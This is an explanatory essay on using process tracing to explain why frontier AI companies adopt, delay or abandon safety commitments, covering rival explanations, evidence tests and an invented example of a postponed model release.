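# Process tracing as a method for explaining frontier AI labs' safety decisions

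## What process tracing is, and which lab decisions need explaining

Process tracing is a method for finding out why something happened in a single case. A researcher writes down rival explanations of the outcome, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for those traces in evidence from inside the case, such as minutes, letters, drafts, interviews and the order of events. Political scientists developed the method and have used it to study the end of the Cold War, European integration and civil wars. It suits decisions that a few people made for reasons that outsiders dispute. Many safety decisions at the companies that build the most capable AI systems fit that description.

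*Process Tracing*, a 2015 collection edited by Bennett and Checkel, defines the method as using evidence about how events within a case unfolded, in what order and in what combination, to develop or test hypotheses about causal mechanisms. A causal mechanism is the chain of actors and actions through which, according to an explanation, a cause produced an outcome. Researchers can't observe causation directly, so they look for observable implications, which are traces that should exist in the record if an explanation is true.

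The standard illustration comes from the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett. Fifty dominoes lie flat on a table. Perhaps the first one toppled and brought down the rest in turn, or perhaps the wind or a bump to the table felled them all. The end state fits every one of these accounts, so telling them apart takes evidence about the steps in between. Someone in the next room may have heard a run of clicks or a single crash. The position of the dominoes also helps, since pieces that each rest on the next suggest a chain and scattered pieces suggest a jolt.

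The term "process tracing" began in American cognitive psychology around 1970, where it meant studying the intermediate steps of a person's thinking. George borrowed it in 1979 for historical case studies. In 1997, Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how much it can prove, which gave the field its hoop and smoking-gun tests. George's 2005 book with Bennett became a standard text. Bennett and Checkel complain that as the term grew popular, it became a buzzword that scholars used without explaining what they had done or how a reader could tell good work from bad.

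### Evidence from inside the case

Process tracing relies on what Henry Brady and David Collier call causal-process observations, which are pieces of information about context, process or mechanism within one case. They contrast these with the data-set observations that statistical analysis needs, each a row of scores for one member of a sample on a shared set of variables.

Arthur Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze" illustrates the difference. A racehorse vanishes from its stable at night, and the guard dog does not bark. Sherlock Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. A statistician might instead compare dogs, locks and thefts across many stables and find that dogs deter thieves, which would be useful to know but would not identify who took this horse. The dog's silence helps explain this theft because of where it falls in the sequence of events. It is not conclusive, since a dog can sleep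 through a theft, so Holmes also needs other kinds of evidence, such as the fact that the drug that put the stable boy to sleep arrived in a dish from the trainer's own household.

Bennett and Checkel compare evidence of this sort to the dye a doctor injects before a scan, which makes blood flow visible without changing it. Their political example is people's private explanations of their actions, which can reveal a motive without affecting the outcome. An internal message explaining why a lab postponed a product launch would be evidence of this type. A press release fits this type less well because its audience includes competitors and regulators who may act on it.

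Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen distinguish three uses of the method. In theory testing, the researcher starts from a general claim, for example that companies loosen their promises when competitors catch up, and checks whether its implications hold in a particular case. In theory building, the researcher starts from a puzzling record and develops a hypothesis that might account for it. Explaining an outcome combines both to account for one event as fully as the evidence allows, and most questions about AI companies' decisions call for this. A hypothesis drawn from a set of documents will naturally fit those documents, so the reasoning can become circular. Bennett and Checkel therefore say that the researcher must test the hypothesis against different and independent evidence, which may come from the same case.

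Critics object that there are always further steps between any two steps, so the tracing never ends. Bennett and Checkel concede that there is no infallible rule for how much detail to go into or how far back to start. They hold that researchers can still make defensible choices about where to stop, and that every explanation remains provisional.

### Why comparing companies does not get far

Researchers usually learn about causes by comparing many cases, but few companies have published AI safety policies. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped originate such policies, counted twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu (2026) still worked with twelve that September in *Silent Revision*, a study of how these policies change. At least as many factors could plausibly have influenced the policies, including competition, regulation,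 investors, staff opinion, the founders' beliefs and recent accidents. No statistical technique can separate the effects of all these factors with only twelve companies.

Zhu's figures show how tight the limit is even for a question about the form of companies' explanations, which is much simpler than a question about causes. One comparison covered eight revisions, three that companies had explained in narrative prose and five that they had explained in an itemised list. Readers of the company's account could not fully identify 70% of the material changes in the narrative group and 61% in the itemised group. Zhu reshuffled the labels in every possible way to see whether chance could produce such a gap, and obtained a p-value of 0.13, too high to rule chance out. There are only 56 ways to assign the labels to eight revisions, so even the most lopsided result could not have brought the p-value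 below 1/56, or about 0.018.

The companies are also not independent of one another, although most statistical tests assume that cases are. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. The policy itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If one company acts partly in response to another, twelve policies provide fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence.

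Each decision also has few close parallels. Anthropic announced in November 2026, eleven days after its stock-market debut, that it had put off training its next model, and it is hard to find a second company in the same position. Comparison is still useful for suggesting explanations and judging what is normal in the industry, but researchers have to rely mainly on evidence from inside each case. An explanation that holds for one company therefore does not automatically apply to another.

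### Labs, frameworks and commitments

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. People in the field call them labs, but they are businesses with products and investors.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, commits the company to tests that detect when a model nears a threshold, and sets out the protections that must follow. All twelve frameworks that METR examined described safeguards on deployment, but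 only nine stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks focus on risks in particular domains more than on catastrophe, so they fit this definition only loosely. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

A safety commitment is narrower than a framework. Zhu defines it as a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". By that definition, the first RSP contained 73 commitments and the first version of OpenAI's framework contained 41. Companies also make commitments in pledges to governments and in rules about who may use their products. Saying that a company "broke its safety commitment" therefore means little unless we know which commitment it was and how strongly the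 company worded it.

### Adopting, delaying and abandoning

Adopting means taking on a commitment that the company did not have before.

A delay can be a sign of caution, when a company holds back a model on safety grounds, or of the opposite, when it is late in doing what it promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such policies, lists six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to a set of international commitments but had not yet published the framework it called for.

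Abandoning a commitment means removing it, weakening it or ceasing to honour it. One document can involve several kinds of decision. In Meta's 2026 revision of its framework, Zhu counted 57 commitments added, 13 strengthened and 11 weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. The thing to explain is therefore usually a particular commitment rather than a whole document.

The main examples from 2023 to November 2026 are these:

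- **2023, adopting.** Leading AI companies make eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later used to score them.
- **19 September 2023, adopting.** Anthropic publishes the first version of its RSP.
- **May 2024, adopting.** Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks. Four more join later.
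- **2024 to 2026, abandoning.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reverse their earlier bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).
- **24 February 2026, abandoning.** Version 3.0 of the RSP takes effect, without the earlier undertaking to pause if required safeguards were not ready.
- **August 2026, delaying.** OpenAI pauses some internal work on its Astra model and puts off the wider release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* followed on 18 August, citing preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.
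- **29 September 2026, adopting.** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
- **30 November 2026, delaying.** Anthropic discloses that it has moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
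- **30 November 2026, adopting.** In the same essay, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, the company's chief executive promises an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving its successors.

### What researchers have done so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full method to a frontier lab's safety decision. The full method involves setting out rival explanations, identifying the observable implications of each, and weighing the evidence for each.

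Zhu comes closest, testing two ideas from the sociology of organisations as explanations for the gaps in companies' accounts of their own revisions. Structural secrecy is Diane Vaughan's term for the way specialisation keeps any part of an organisation from seeing the whole, without anyone intending to hide it. Decoupling means showing outsiders a formal policy while actual practice follows other rules. Structural secrecy should produce uneven gaps that do not favour the company, while decoupling should make unflattering changes harder to see. On a strict reading, the companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones, which fits decoupling. But for a third of all material changes, the accounts named only the general class of commitment involved, which Zhu finds more consistent with structural secrecy.

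Zhu reasons as a process tracer does, deriving different predictions from different mechanisms. But the evidence is a pattern across eight revisions by six companies, with nothing on who proposed a change or what they feared. Zhu declines to infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new parts. The coding also has a weakness, because apart from Zhu only Claude models checked it, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the sample.

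Other work measures what companies promised or did and leaves the causes aside. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The study of the White House commitments gave companies scores from 13.3% to 83.3% for carrying out those commitments. The scores cannot explain why companies differed so widely, because a low score could equally result from indifference, a shortage of staff or a deliberate change of policy.

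Researchers already use process tracing on related subjects. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) applies it to six cases of AI in American welfare agencies, which are public bodies with different disclosure duties from labs. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) uses it to follow the internal steps of AI tutoring systems, where software logs every exchange. Researchers studying corporate decisions have no such record. Perhaps the nearest model for a study of a lab is Steinsson's 2024 account of how Wikipedia became a trustworthy source, which tests whether the change came from struggles among its editors or from causes outside the site. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) re-examines that study and five others. It finds a smoking gun in only one, a study of a Norwegian benefits reform, where a letter stated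 outright why policymakers had changed course.

Participants have also written accounts of the labs themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sets out the original goals of responsible scaling policies and the reasons for the 2026 revision. Its writer worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of such policies. A process tracer would treat a post like this as testimony, which is valuable for what its writer was in a position to know and can be checked against other records.

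## Defining the outcome and writing down rival explanations

A process-tracing study starts with a description of the outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, advises researchers to take good snapshots of a situation at several points in time before they analyse how it changed. For a safety framework, the snapshots are its successive versions, which a researcher can compare line by line to establish what the company had committed to on each date.

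### Three questions about one decision

"Why did the lab change its policy?" usually combines three questions: why the lab made the change at all, why it acted at that time, and why the change took the form it did. For example, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its RSP in February 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that executives had lost faith in the commitment over two years, that they acted in February because a new model was nearly ready, and that lawyers chose the wording. A researcher looking for a single cause would find evidence of all three and have trouble reconciling it.

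Each question also contains a comparison. Asking why Anthropic removed the undertaking rather than keeping it is different from asking why the company removed it rather than narrowing it. Collier, borrowing from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, calls the set of alternatives a "contrast space". Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, add that there must be a reason to think each alternative could have happened. If no plausible alternative existed, they argue, nobody made a real choice and process tracing adds little. This would apply to a company that withdrew a model because a court ordered it to.

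The timing and form of an outcome can also help explain why it happened. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, argues that different causes can produce the same general type of outcome but typically give it different features, such as its date, its duration and whether it sped up. One of Wang's examples is the Soviet leadership's decision not to use force in 1989. Scholars have attributed it to a shift in the balance of power, to a change in the ruling coalition, and to lessons from the failed war in Afghanistan. Andrew Bennett favoured the Afghanistan explanation because Soviet policy shifted at about the time leaders would have absorbed those lessons.

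Such inferences depend on background assumptions. Wang cites research suggesting that when institutions appear quickly, a few leaders probably built them alone, because wide consultation takes time. At an AI company where hundreds of staff can comment on a draft in an afternoon, speed would be weaker evidence that leaders acted alone.

### Six rival explanations

In *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, a guide for the World Bank's evaluators, Beach and Raimondo (2025) write each step of an explanation as an actor, an action and a clause beginning with "because". This format makes gaps easy to spot. For example, "Competition led the lab to drop its commitment" leaves out the people who acted and what they did. They also advise keeping to a few key episodes, because finding evidence for every meeting would take too long.

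Suppose that a company drops a commitment to hold back its models until certain safeguards are ready. At least six explanations are worth testing:

- Commercial competition. A competitor releases a stronger model and sales staff report that customers are leaving. Executives drop the commitment because they expect another delay to cost them more customers.
- Sincere belief about risk, or learning. Researchers run new tests and conclude that the safeguards do little good. Executives drop the commitment because the researchers have persuaded them that it doesn't make anyone safer.
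- Anticipation of regulation. Legislators draft a bill that would hold companies to their published promises, and the company's lawyers warn that this promise could become a liability. Executives withdraw it because they expect the bill to pass.
- Imitation of other firms. Another lab publishes a framework with no such commitment. Policy staff copy it because they are unsure what a good framework needs, and doing what others do is easy to defend.
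- Pressure from staff or factions. The head of the product team, tired of waiting for the safety team's approval, recruits allies and threatens to leave. Executives give way because they can't ship anything without that team.
- Pressure from government. Officials tell the company that they want its models without delay and hint that a contract depends on it. Executives comply because they want the contract.

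Anticipation of regulation is easy to confuse with government pressure. A company that anticipates regulation acts on its own forecast of what the law will be, and may do so without any contact from officials. Government pressure means that an official has asked the company for something.

Most of these causes can push in either direction. Competition might lead one company to drop a commitment and another to adopt one, for instance to reassure business customers. Staff may press for stricter or looser rules. A researcher therefore has to say in advance which way each cause should have pushed in the case being studied, because otherwise "competition" would fit any result.

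Bennett and Checkel suggest checking a list like this against the main categories of social explanation, which include material power, institutional constraints, and norms or legitimacy. They also recommend looking at how participants and journalists explain the event. The six explanations do fairly well on these checks, but they leave out ordinary engineering trouble, so any study of a delayed release should add the possibility that the model didn't work yet.

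The table below gives observable implications for each explanation. The last column lists findings that would count against the explanation. It matters as much as the middle column, because an explanation that rules nothing out can't be tested.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What should be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Internal estimates of the revenue that the commitment would cost; a decision soon after a competitor's release | A draft of the same change from before the competitor's release |
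| Sincere belief or learning | A test result or argument that reached executives before they changed course; the same reasons in private messages as in public statements | Private messages in which executives treat the safety reasons as a cover story |
| Anticipation of regulation | Legal advice about a pending bill; new wording that follows the bill's definitions | Unchanged plans after legislators abandon the bill |
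| Imitation of other firms | The other firm's policy in the drafting team's files; borrowed features that don't suit the borrower | A finished draft from before the other firm published |
| Pressure from staff or factions | Petitions, disputes or threats to resign before the decision; a final text that splits the difference between two camps | Agreement among executives on the final terms before anyone objected |
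| Pressure from government | Letters or meetings in which officials made a request; a decision that matches the request | A settled decision from before the first contact with officials |

These entries are starting points to adapt to each case. An early draft counts against the competition account only if executives had no idea that the competitor's model was coming. Similar wording is weak evidence of imitation when both texts could have a common source. Beach and Raimondo faced this problem when they asked whether a World Bank report had shaped a country's reforms, because a think tank in that country had reached similar conclusions. Two labs may likewise have taken advice from the same outside group, such as METR.

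### Who decides when "the lab" decides

Five of the six chains end with "executives", as if executives thought alike and their orders determined the outcome. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison showed how much that assumption can hide. He explained the Cuban missile crisis three times, each time using a different model of how governments act.

In the rational-actor model, a government acts like a single person who weighs the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. On this account, the United States chose a naval blockade of Cuba because it was firmer than doing nothing and less dangerous than an air strike. In the organisational model, a government's actions are largely the output of departments following their routines. Soviet crews in Cuba left their missile sites without camouflage, where American spy planes could photograph them. That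 is a poor strategy for a secret deployment, but it makes sense if the crews built the sites as they always had at home. In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs and stakes push for different choices, and the result may be something none of them wanted at the start. President Kennedy's military chiefs pressed for an air strike, while his brother and his defence secretary came to favour the blockade.

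Allison's models describe how a cause reaches a decision, so they aren't rivals to the six explanations. Competition could work through any of the models. A chief executive might calculate that a delay would hurt the company too much. Managers might have set a launch date months earlier to match a competitor's, leaving the testing team to run whatever tests fit in the time left, without anyone making a decision about safety. Or a competitor's success might strengthen the head of product in an old argument with the head of safety. Competition made the lab cut its testing in all three cases, but the evidence would be a strategy memo in the first, a project calendar in the second and records of disputes in the third. A researcher who looked only for the memo could wrongly conclude that competition played no part.

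A rational-actor explanation can also easily become circular, if the researcher infers a company's preferences from the same decision they are meant to explain. Bennett and Checkel recommend first inferring preferences from earlier statements and actions, especially ones that involved a sacrifice, and then using them to explain the later decision. The researcher also has to establish what information the decision-makers had and when they got it, because a test result that arrived a week after a chief executive held back a model can't explain that decision.

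### Rivals that can both be true

Cases where only one explanation can be right are exceedingly rare in social science, according to Sherry Zaks, yet much of the advice on process tracing assumes them. *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (Zaks 2017) sorts pairs of explanations into four types: mutually exclusive, coincident, congruent and inclusive. Only mutually exclusive explanations rule each other out, so at most one of them can be true.

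Some explanations of lab decisions exclude each other. For example, either a safety argument helped persuade the executives, or they decided without it and used it afterwards as a justification. But most pairs among the six are compatible. Fear of a competitor and advice about a bill might have given executives separate reasons to act. One cause might also have led to another, as when a competitor's release prompts executives to ask whether a costly safeguard works, and researchers then conclude that it doesn't. Competition and learning both contribute to the decision in that case, so the question of which was the real cause has no good answer.

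Researchers who treat compatible causes as exclusive can reject a true explanation without finding any evidence against it. Suppose a researcher finds an email in which the sales director complains of losing customers to a competitor. The director might have sent it whether or not the executives had also lost faith in the safeguard, so it barely changes the probability that they had. But a researcher who assumes that competition and sincere belief are exclusive will count the email's support for competition as evidence against belief.

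Zaks uses the Fashoda crisis of 1898 to illustrate the problem. Britain and France came close to war over the upper Nile, and France backed down. Bennett and Checkel describe two explanations. Christopher Layne argued that France backed down because Britain was militarily stronger. Kenneth Schultz agreed that power mattered but added that Britain's threat became believable once the government and the opposition both backed it in public. Bennett and Checkel find Schultz more convincing, because his account also explains why France, the weaker side, had challenged Britain at all. But Schultz's account includes the difference in military power too, so evidence of British strength can't count for Layne and against Schultz. When Zaks reanalysed Schultz's study, taking into account how the rival explanations relate to each other, the same evidence supported new and sometimes contradictory conclusions.

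Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply that researchers can word their hypotheses so that they exclude each other even where the causes overlap. At most one of "competition alone", "belief alone" and "competition and belief together" can be true of a given decision. Distinguishing causes from hypotheses about causes helps, and the solution works well for two causes. But six causes have 63 possible combinations, too many to test, even before counting the ways the causes in each could interact. Researchers therefore have to pick a handful of plausible combinations and explain the choice, and their conclusion will hold only relative to that handful.

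### Several routes to one outcome, and how far back to trace

Methodologists use the term equifinality when several different routes can lead to the same outcome. It is one reason a plausible story is not enough. Bennett and Checkel give an example from Checkel's own work, which traced how persuasive arguments changed decision-makers' minds. Critics pointed out that he had ignored the wider public debate. The arguments might have worked because that debate had already made them respectable. A study of a lab could make the same mistake by crediting a persuasive safety researcher with a change that the whole industry had come to accept.

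The starting point affects which causal paths a researcher can see. A history of the Cuban missile crisis could begin on the day Kennedy learned of the missiles, or with the Russian Revolution of 1917. Bennett and Checkel say the right choice depends on the question, and they recommend starting at a critical juncture, a moment when events could have gone more than one way, or when an important person arrived or gained new powers. A researcher can also start too early. Robert Putnam began his explanation of the political differences between northern and southern Italy in the eleventh century, and critics complained that he had skipped long stretches of history and played down more recent events.

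Ricks and Liu would start the timeline when the supposed cause first appears and end it at the outcome or shortly after. That rule gives each rival explanation its own starting date. For the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment, an explanation based on changing beliefs would have to go back at least to September 2023, when the company published its first RSP. An explanation based on government pressure might start with a single meeting. The fairest timeline starts at the earliest of these dates, because a later start would leave out evidence that some explanations need.

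Researchers should also look at the moments when a change could have happened and didn't. If they think a competitor's release in 2026 made Anthropic drop its commitment, they need to explain why competitors' earlier releases didn't. Perhaps the earlier models posed less of a threat, or something else had changed by 2026.

Bennett and Checkel advise researchers to stop collecting a type of evidence once more of it is unlikely to change the conclusion. Someone trying to find out whether an animal is a duck learns no more from a thousand quacks than from a few, and would do better to watch how it flies. Similarly, ten interviews in which a company's executives repeat its press release are worth little more than one.

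### Guarding against hindsight

People who know the outcome tend to see earlier events as leading to it. The main protection against this is to write down what each explanation predicts before reading the evidence. Ricks and Liu set out seven steps, five of which come before any data collection. In those five, the researcher states the hypotheses, builds a timeline, draws a diagram of the causal chain, identifies what else could have happened at each point, and works out what would have followed. In the last two, the researcher looks for evidence on the main hypothesis and then for evidence on its rivals.

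Bennett and Checkel warn against giving one explanation a "first mover advantage", where a researcher traces a favourite in detail and turns to the others only to deal with facts it can't easily explain. They prefer to set out the predictions of all the rivals first and then weigh the evidence for and against each. Even when a researcher searches equally hard for each explanation, the written accounts may differ in length, because some explanations fail quickly. But a researcher who requests interviews with ten product managers and one safety researcher is searching unevenly, and will probably hear more about competition. A log of the searches made for each rival would let readers judge whether the effort was fair.

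Bennett and Checkel offer ten criteria of good practice, which they present as a checklist and a starting point:

1. Look widely for alternative explanations.
2. Be equally tough on all of them.
3. Consider the possible biases of the sources.
4. Ask whether the case is one where an explanation was especially likely or unlikely to hold. If competition fails to explain a decision by a company that was losing customers, the failure is more telling than it would be for a company with a secure lead.
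5. Justify the starting point.
6. Gather varied evidence persistently, and justify the decision to stop.
7. Add comparisons with other cases where they are feasible and help to answer the question.
8. Stay open to explanations that nobody thought of at the start.
9. Work out what steps should have led to the outcome if an explanation is true.
10. Accept that good process tracing is sometimes inconclusive.

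A researcher can go further and pre-register the study by depositing a dated plan in a public registry before examining the data. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials, partly so that nobody can change the question after seeing the results. For a study of an AI lab, the plan would list the rival explanations, the observable implications of each, the sources to search, and the findings that would count against each explanation.

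Critics object that qualitative research can't truly be pre-registered. The researcher chose the case because of its outcome, has followed it in the news for months, and can't forget what the company said. The eighth criterion also seems to conflict with a fixed plan, since the researcher may find the best explanation only by reading the documents.

The objection is partly right, because registering a plan can't make researchers ignorant of evidence they have already seen. But they can still register predictions about evidence they haven't seen. Bennett and Checkel recommend predicting what documents will show before they become available. Checkel did this in his research on how international organisations influence the people who work in them. He based his predictions on interviews and published documents, and previously classified meeting minutes later confirmed them. Researchers can also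 add new explanations after registering a plan. If they date every amendment, readers can tell which explanations came before the evidence and which came after, and can ask for fresh evidence on the later ones.

Some methodologists think the order matters less than this suggests. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier notes that Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman have used Bayesian probability to justify moving back and forth between evidence and hypotheses. On this view, evidence counts by how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another, whether the evidence or the explanation came first. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, disputes the claim that the Bayesian method prevents confirmation bias, and concludes that in its current state it introduces more bias than it corrects in numerous respects. The Bayesian argument holds for a perfect reasoner, but people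 who have already read a document are likely to overestimate how strongly their favourite explanation predicted it. A dated prediction is a check on that. Much of the evidence about AI labs is still private, so researchers can still make predictions about it. For example, a researcher could register what each rival explanation implies about the internal drafts of Anthropic's 2026 policy, and compare those predictions with the drafts if a court case makes them public.

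## The four tests for a piece of evidence

A researcher with a list of predictions also needs to know how strongly each one tests the explanation. An executive's speech about safety is weaker evidence about a postponed launch than the order that postponed it. Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, rates predictions by their certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the evidence must exist whenever the explanation is true. It is unique if no other plausible explanation would produce the same evidence.

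Certainty determines how much a researcher learns by looking for the evidence and not finding it. Uniqueness determines how much the researcher learns by finding it. Combining the two gives four tests:

| | Not unique | Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Hoop test | Doubly decisive test |
| Not certain | Straw-in-the-wind test | Smoking-gun test |

Van Evera illustrates the tests with crimes. Whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day is a hoop test, because a suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state doesn't prove guilt. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, though many murderers avoid being seen. A bank camera that records the robbers' faces can establish a suspect's guilt or innocence. Tests this conclusive are rare, and Van Evera says that most predictions researchers work with are straws in the wind. For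 example, if Hitler ordered the Holocaust, he would probably have left a written order. None exists, yet historians agree that he gave the order.

### An invented delay

In this invented example, an AI company plans to release a model on 16 March. On 2 March its evaluators finish a safety evaluation of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model fails. On 9 March executives postpone the release until May. The explanation to test is that the failed evaluation caused the delay. The main rival explanation is that the company didn't have enough chips to serve the customers it expected.

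The order of events provides a hoop test. If the failed evaluation caused the delay, the evaluation must have finished before executives decided. It finished a week before, so the explanation passes the test. But this company evaluates every model before release, so the evaluation would have finished on 2 March even if a problem with chips had been the only cause of the delay.

Suppose a researcher obtains a memo, dated 9 March, in which the chief executive orders the delay because of the evaluation result. If a chip shortage had caused the delay, nobody would normally write that, so the memo is a smoking gun. Not finding such a memo would only slightly weaken the explanation, because the chief executive could have given the order in a meeting.

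The chief executive also often speaks in public about the risks of AI. Someone who does so is perhaps a little more likely to hold back a model on safety grounds. But the chief executive made similar speeches before releasing earlier models on time, so the speeches are straw-in-the-wind evidence.

A doubly decisive test would need a record that rules out every other reason. Suppose a launch goes ahead automatically once eight managers approve it, and software logs each manager's answer. On 9 March the log contains seven approvals, including the chip manager's, and a refusal from the head of safety, who cites the evaluation. This confirms the explanation and eliminates the rival explanation. If the head of safety had approved the launch and the chip manager had refused, the log would have eliminated the first explanation.

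Few companies keep such a record, but a researcher can sometimes get the same result by combining weaker tests. Collier shows how Sherlock Holmes does this in "Silver Blaze", where a racehorse's trainer is found with his head shattered. Two hoop tests clear the human suspects. A stranger seen near the stable could not have drugged the stable boy's dinner, and the trainer could not have hit himself that hard. Several weaker clues then suggest that the horse kicked him when he tried to injure it. This method works only if the list of suspects is complete. A researcher who ruled out chips, legal trouble and software bugs as reasons for a delayed launch would still get the wrong answer if the company had postponed it to avoid a competitor's launch.

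### What passing and failing do to the rivals

Collier, adapting earlier work by Andrew Bennett, defines the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for affirming an explanation. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a hoop test, sufficient but not necessary for a smoking-gun test, both for a doubly decisive test, and neither for a straw-in-the-wind test. "Necessary" and "sufficient" here describe what the researcher may conclude, not how the cause worked. Calling the hoop test "necessary" doesn't mean the company would have launched on time if the model had passed its evaluation.

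Collier's table also gives the effect of each result on rival explanations:

| Test | Effect of passing | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Supports the explanation slightly; weakens rivals slightly | Weakens the explanation slightly; strengthens rivals slightly |
| Hoop | Keeps the explanation alive; weakens rivals somewhat | Eliminates the explanation; strengthens rivals somewhat |
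| Smoking gun | Confirms the explanation; weakens rivals substantially | Weakens the explanation somewhat; strengthens rivals somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | Confirms the explanation; eliminates rivals | Eliminates the explanation; strengthens rivals substantially |

Passing a hoop test usually weakens some rival explanations, because they predict the evidence less firmly than others do. If every rival predicted the evidence equally well, it couldn't count against any of them.

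The last row holds only when the explanations exclude each other, which Zaks considers rare. Rohlfing (2014), in *Comparative Hypothesis Testing via Process Tracing*, points out that evidence can be unique to one explanation without contradicting another. If the log in the invented case contained refusals from both the head of safety and the chip manager, the head of safety's refusal would not rule out the chip shortage as an explanation.

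Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, adds that a hoop test for an explanation is also a smoking-gun test for its denial. If the evaluation had finished after the decision, the explanation "the evaluation caused the delay" would fail its hoop test, and the same fact would strongly support "the evaluation did not cause the delay". Bennett also calls his earlier use of "necessary" and "sufficient" misleading, because researchers can never be completely certain when a better explanation may exist, some evidence is always unavailable, and records contain mistakes. For example, the date on an evaluation report might be the day someone filed it, well after executives had heard the result.

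### What makes a test strong

Two tests of the same type can differ greatly in strength. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing a hoop test supports a hypothesis more strongly when the required evidence is rare. For instance, the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women had unusually high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should have had relatively high rates of literacy and survival. They did, and because this was unusual for a poor region, passing the test gave the claim real support, though not proof.

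The hoop test in the invented case is easy, because every model the company releases would pass it. A harder test would be whether the company repeated the evaluation before the release in May. If the failure caused the delay, executives would almost certainly have wanted to see the model pass. If the company had rarely repeated an evaluation before, a repeat this time would be good evidence that the failure caused the delay.

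Rarity matters in the opposite way for smoking guns, because failing to find common evidence damages an explanation more than failing to find rare evidence. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala consumed few calories. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed that they did. It was common across India but comparatively rare in Kerala, which Mahoney says counts heavily against the idea. Similarly, the lack of a memo means little at a company where executives seldom write down their reasons, but if a company records a reason for every schedule change, the lack of any reference to the evaluation would seriously weaken the explanation.

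Every test also depends on a generalisation that the researcher brings to the case. Mahoney takes an example from Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions, which assumed that peasants need some land and some independence from landlords to form strong communities. Peasants in eastern Prussia had at most tiny plots and worked under close supervision, so Skocpol concluded that strong communities did not exist there. This conclusion follows logically if the generalisation is true, but if the generalisation is in serious doubt, the test is only a straw-in-the-wind test.

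Both of the stronger tests in the invented case could weaken in this way. The hoop test is strong only if executives can't act on an evaluation until it ends. But evaluators may report findings as they go. At a company where they do, an evaluation that ended on 12 March would count only slightly against the explanation, because executives might have heard bad news on 6 March. The researcher can fix the test by asking whether any bad result had reached executives by 9 March.

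The memo is a smoking gun only if chief executives give their real reasons in internal messages. A chief executive who expects a court or a regulator to read the memo has a motive to cite safety whatever the real reason. Collier makes a similar point about the surgical knife that investigators find with the dead trainer. The knife proves that he meant to harm the horse if nobody would carry one for an innocent purpose, but only suggests it if the knife is just a little unusual.

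The most useful generalisations are often obvious. Mahoney notes that a near-platitude makes a good basis for a test because hardly anyone doubts it. For example, "people can't react to news they haven't heard" is safer to rely on than any theory of how companies behave under competition.

Researchers can sometimes derive the generalisation from data. In *Justifying Models*, Humphreys and Jacobs simulated 1,000 cases for each type of test, with the supposed cause occurring at random, and used the results to estimate how much could be learned from a clue about a single case. In the hoop test, finding the clue raised the probability that the cause had a positive effect from 46% to 50%, while not finding it lowered the probability to 4%. In a separate exercise that allowed for hidden factors that might influence both the cause and the outcome, the clue was almost uninformative, even with large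 amounts of data. AI companies don't fail evaluations at random, so researchers who study them have to defend their generalisations with common sense and evidence from other organisations.

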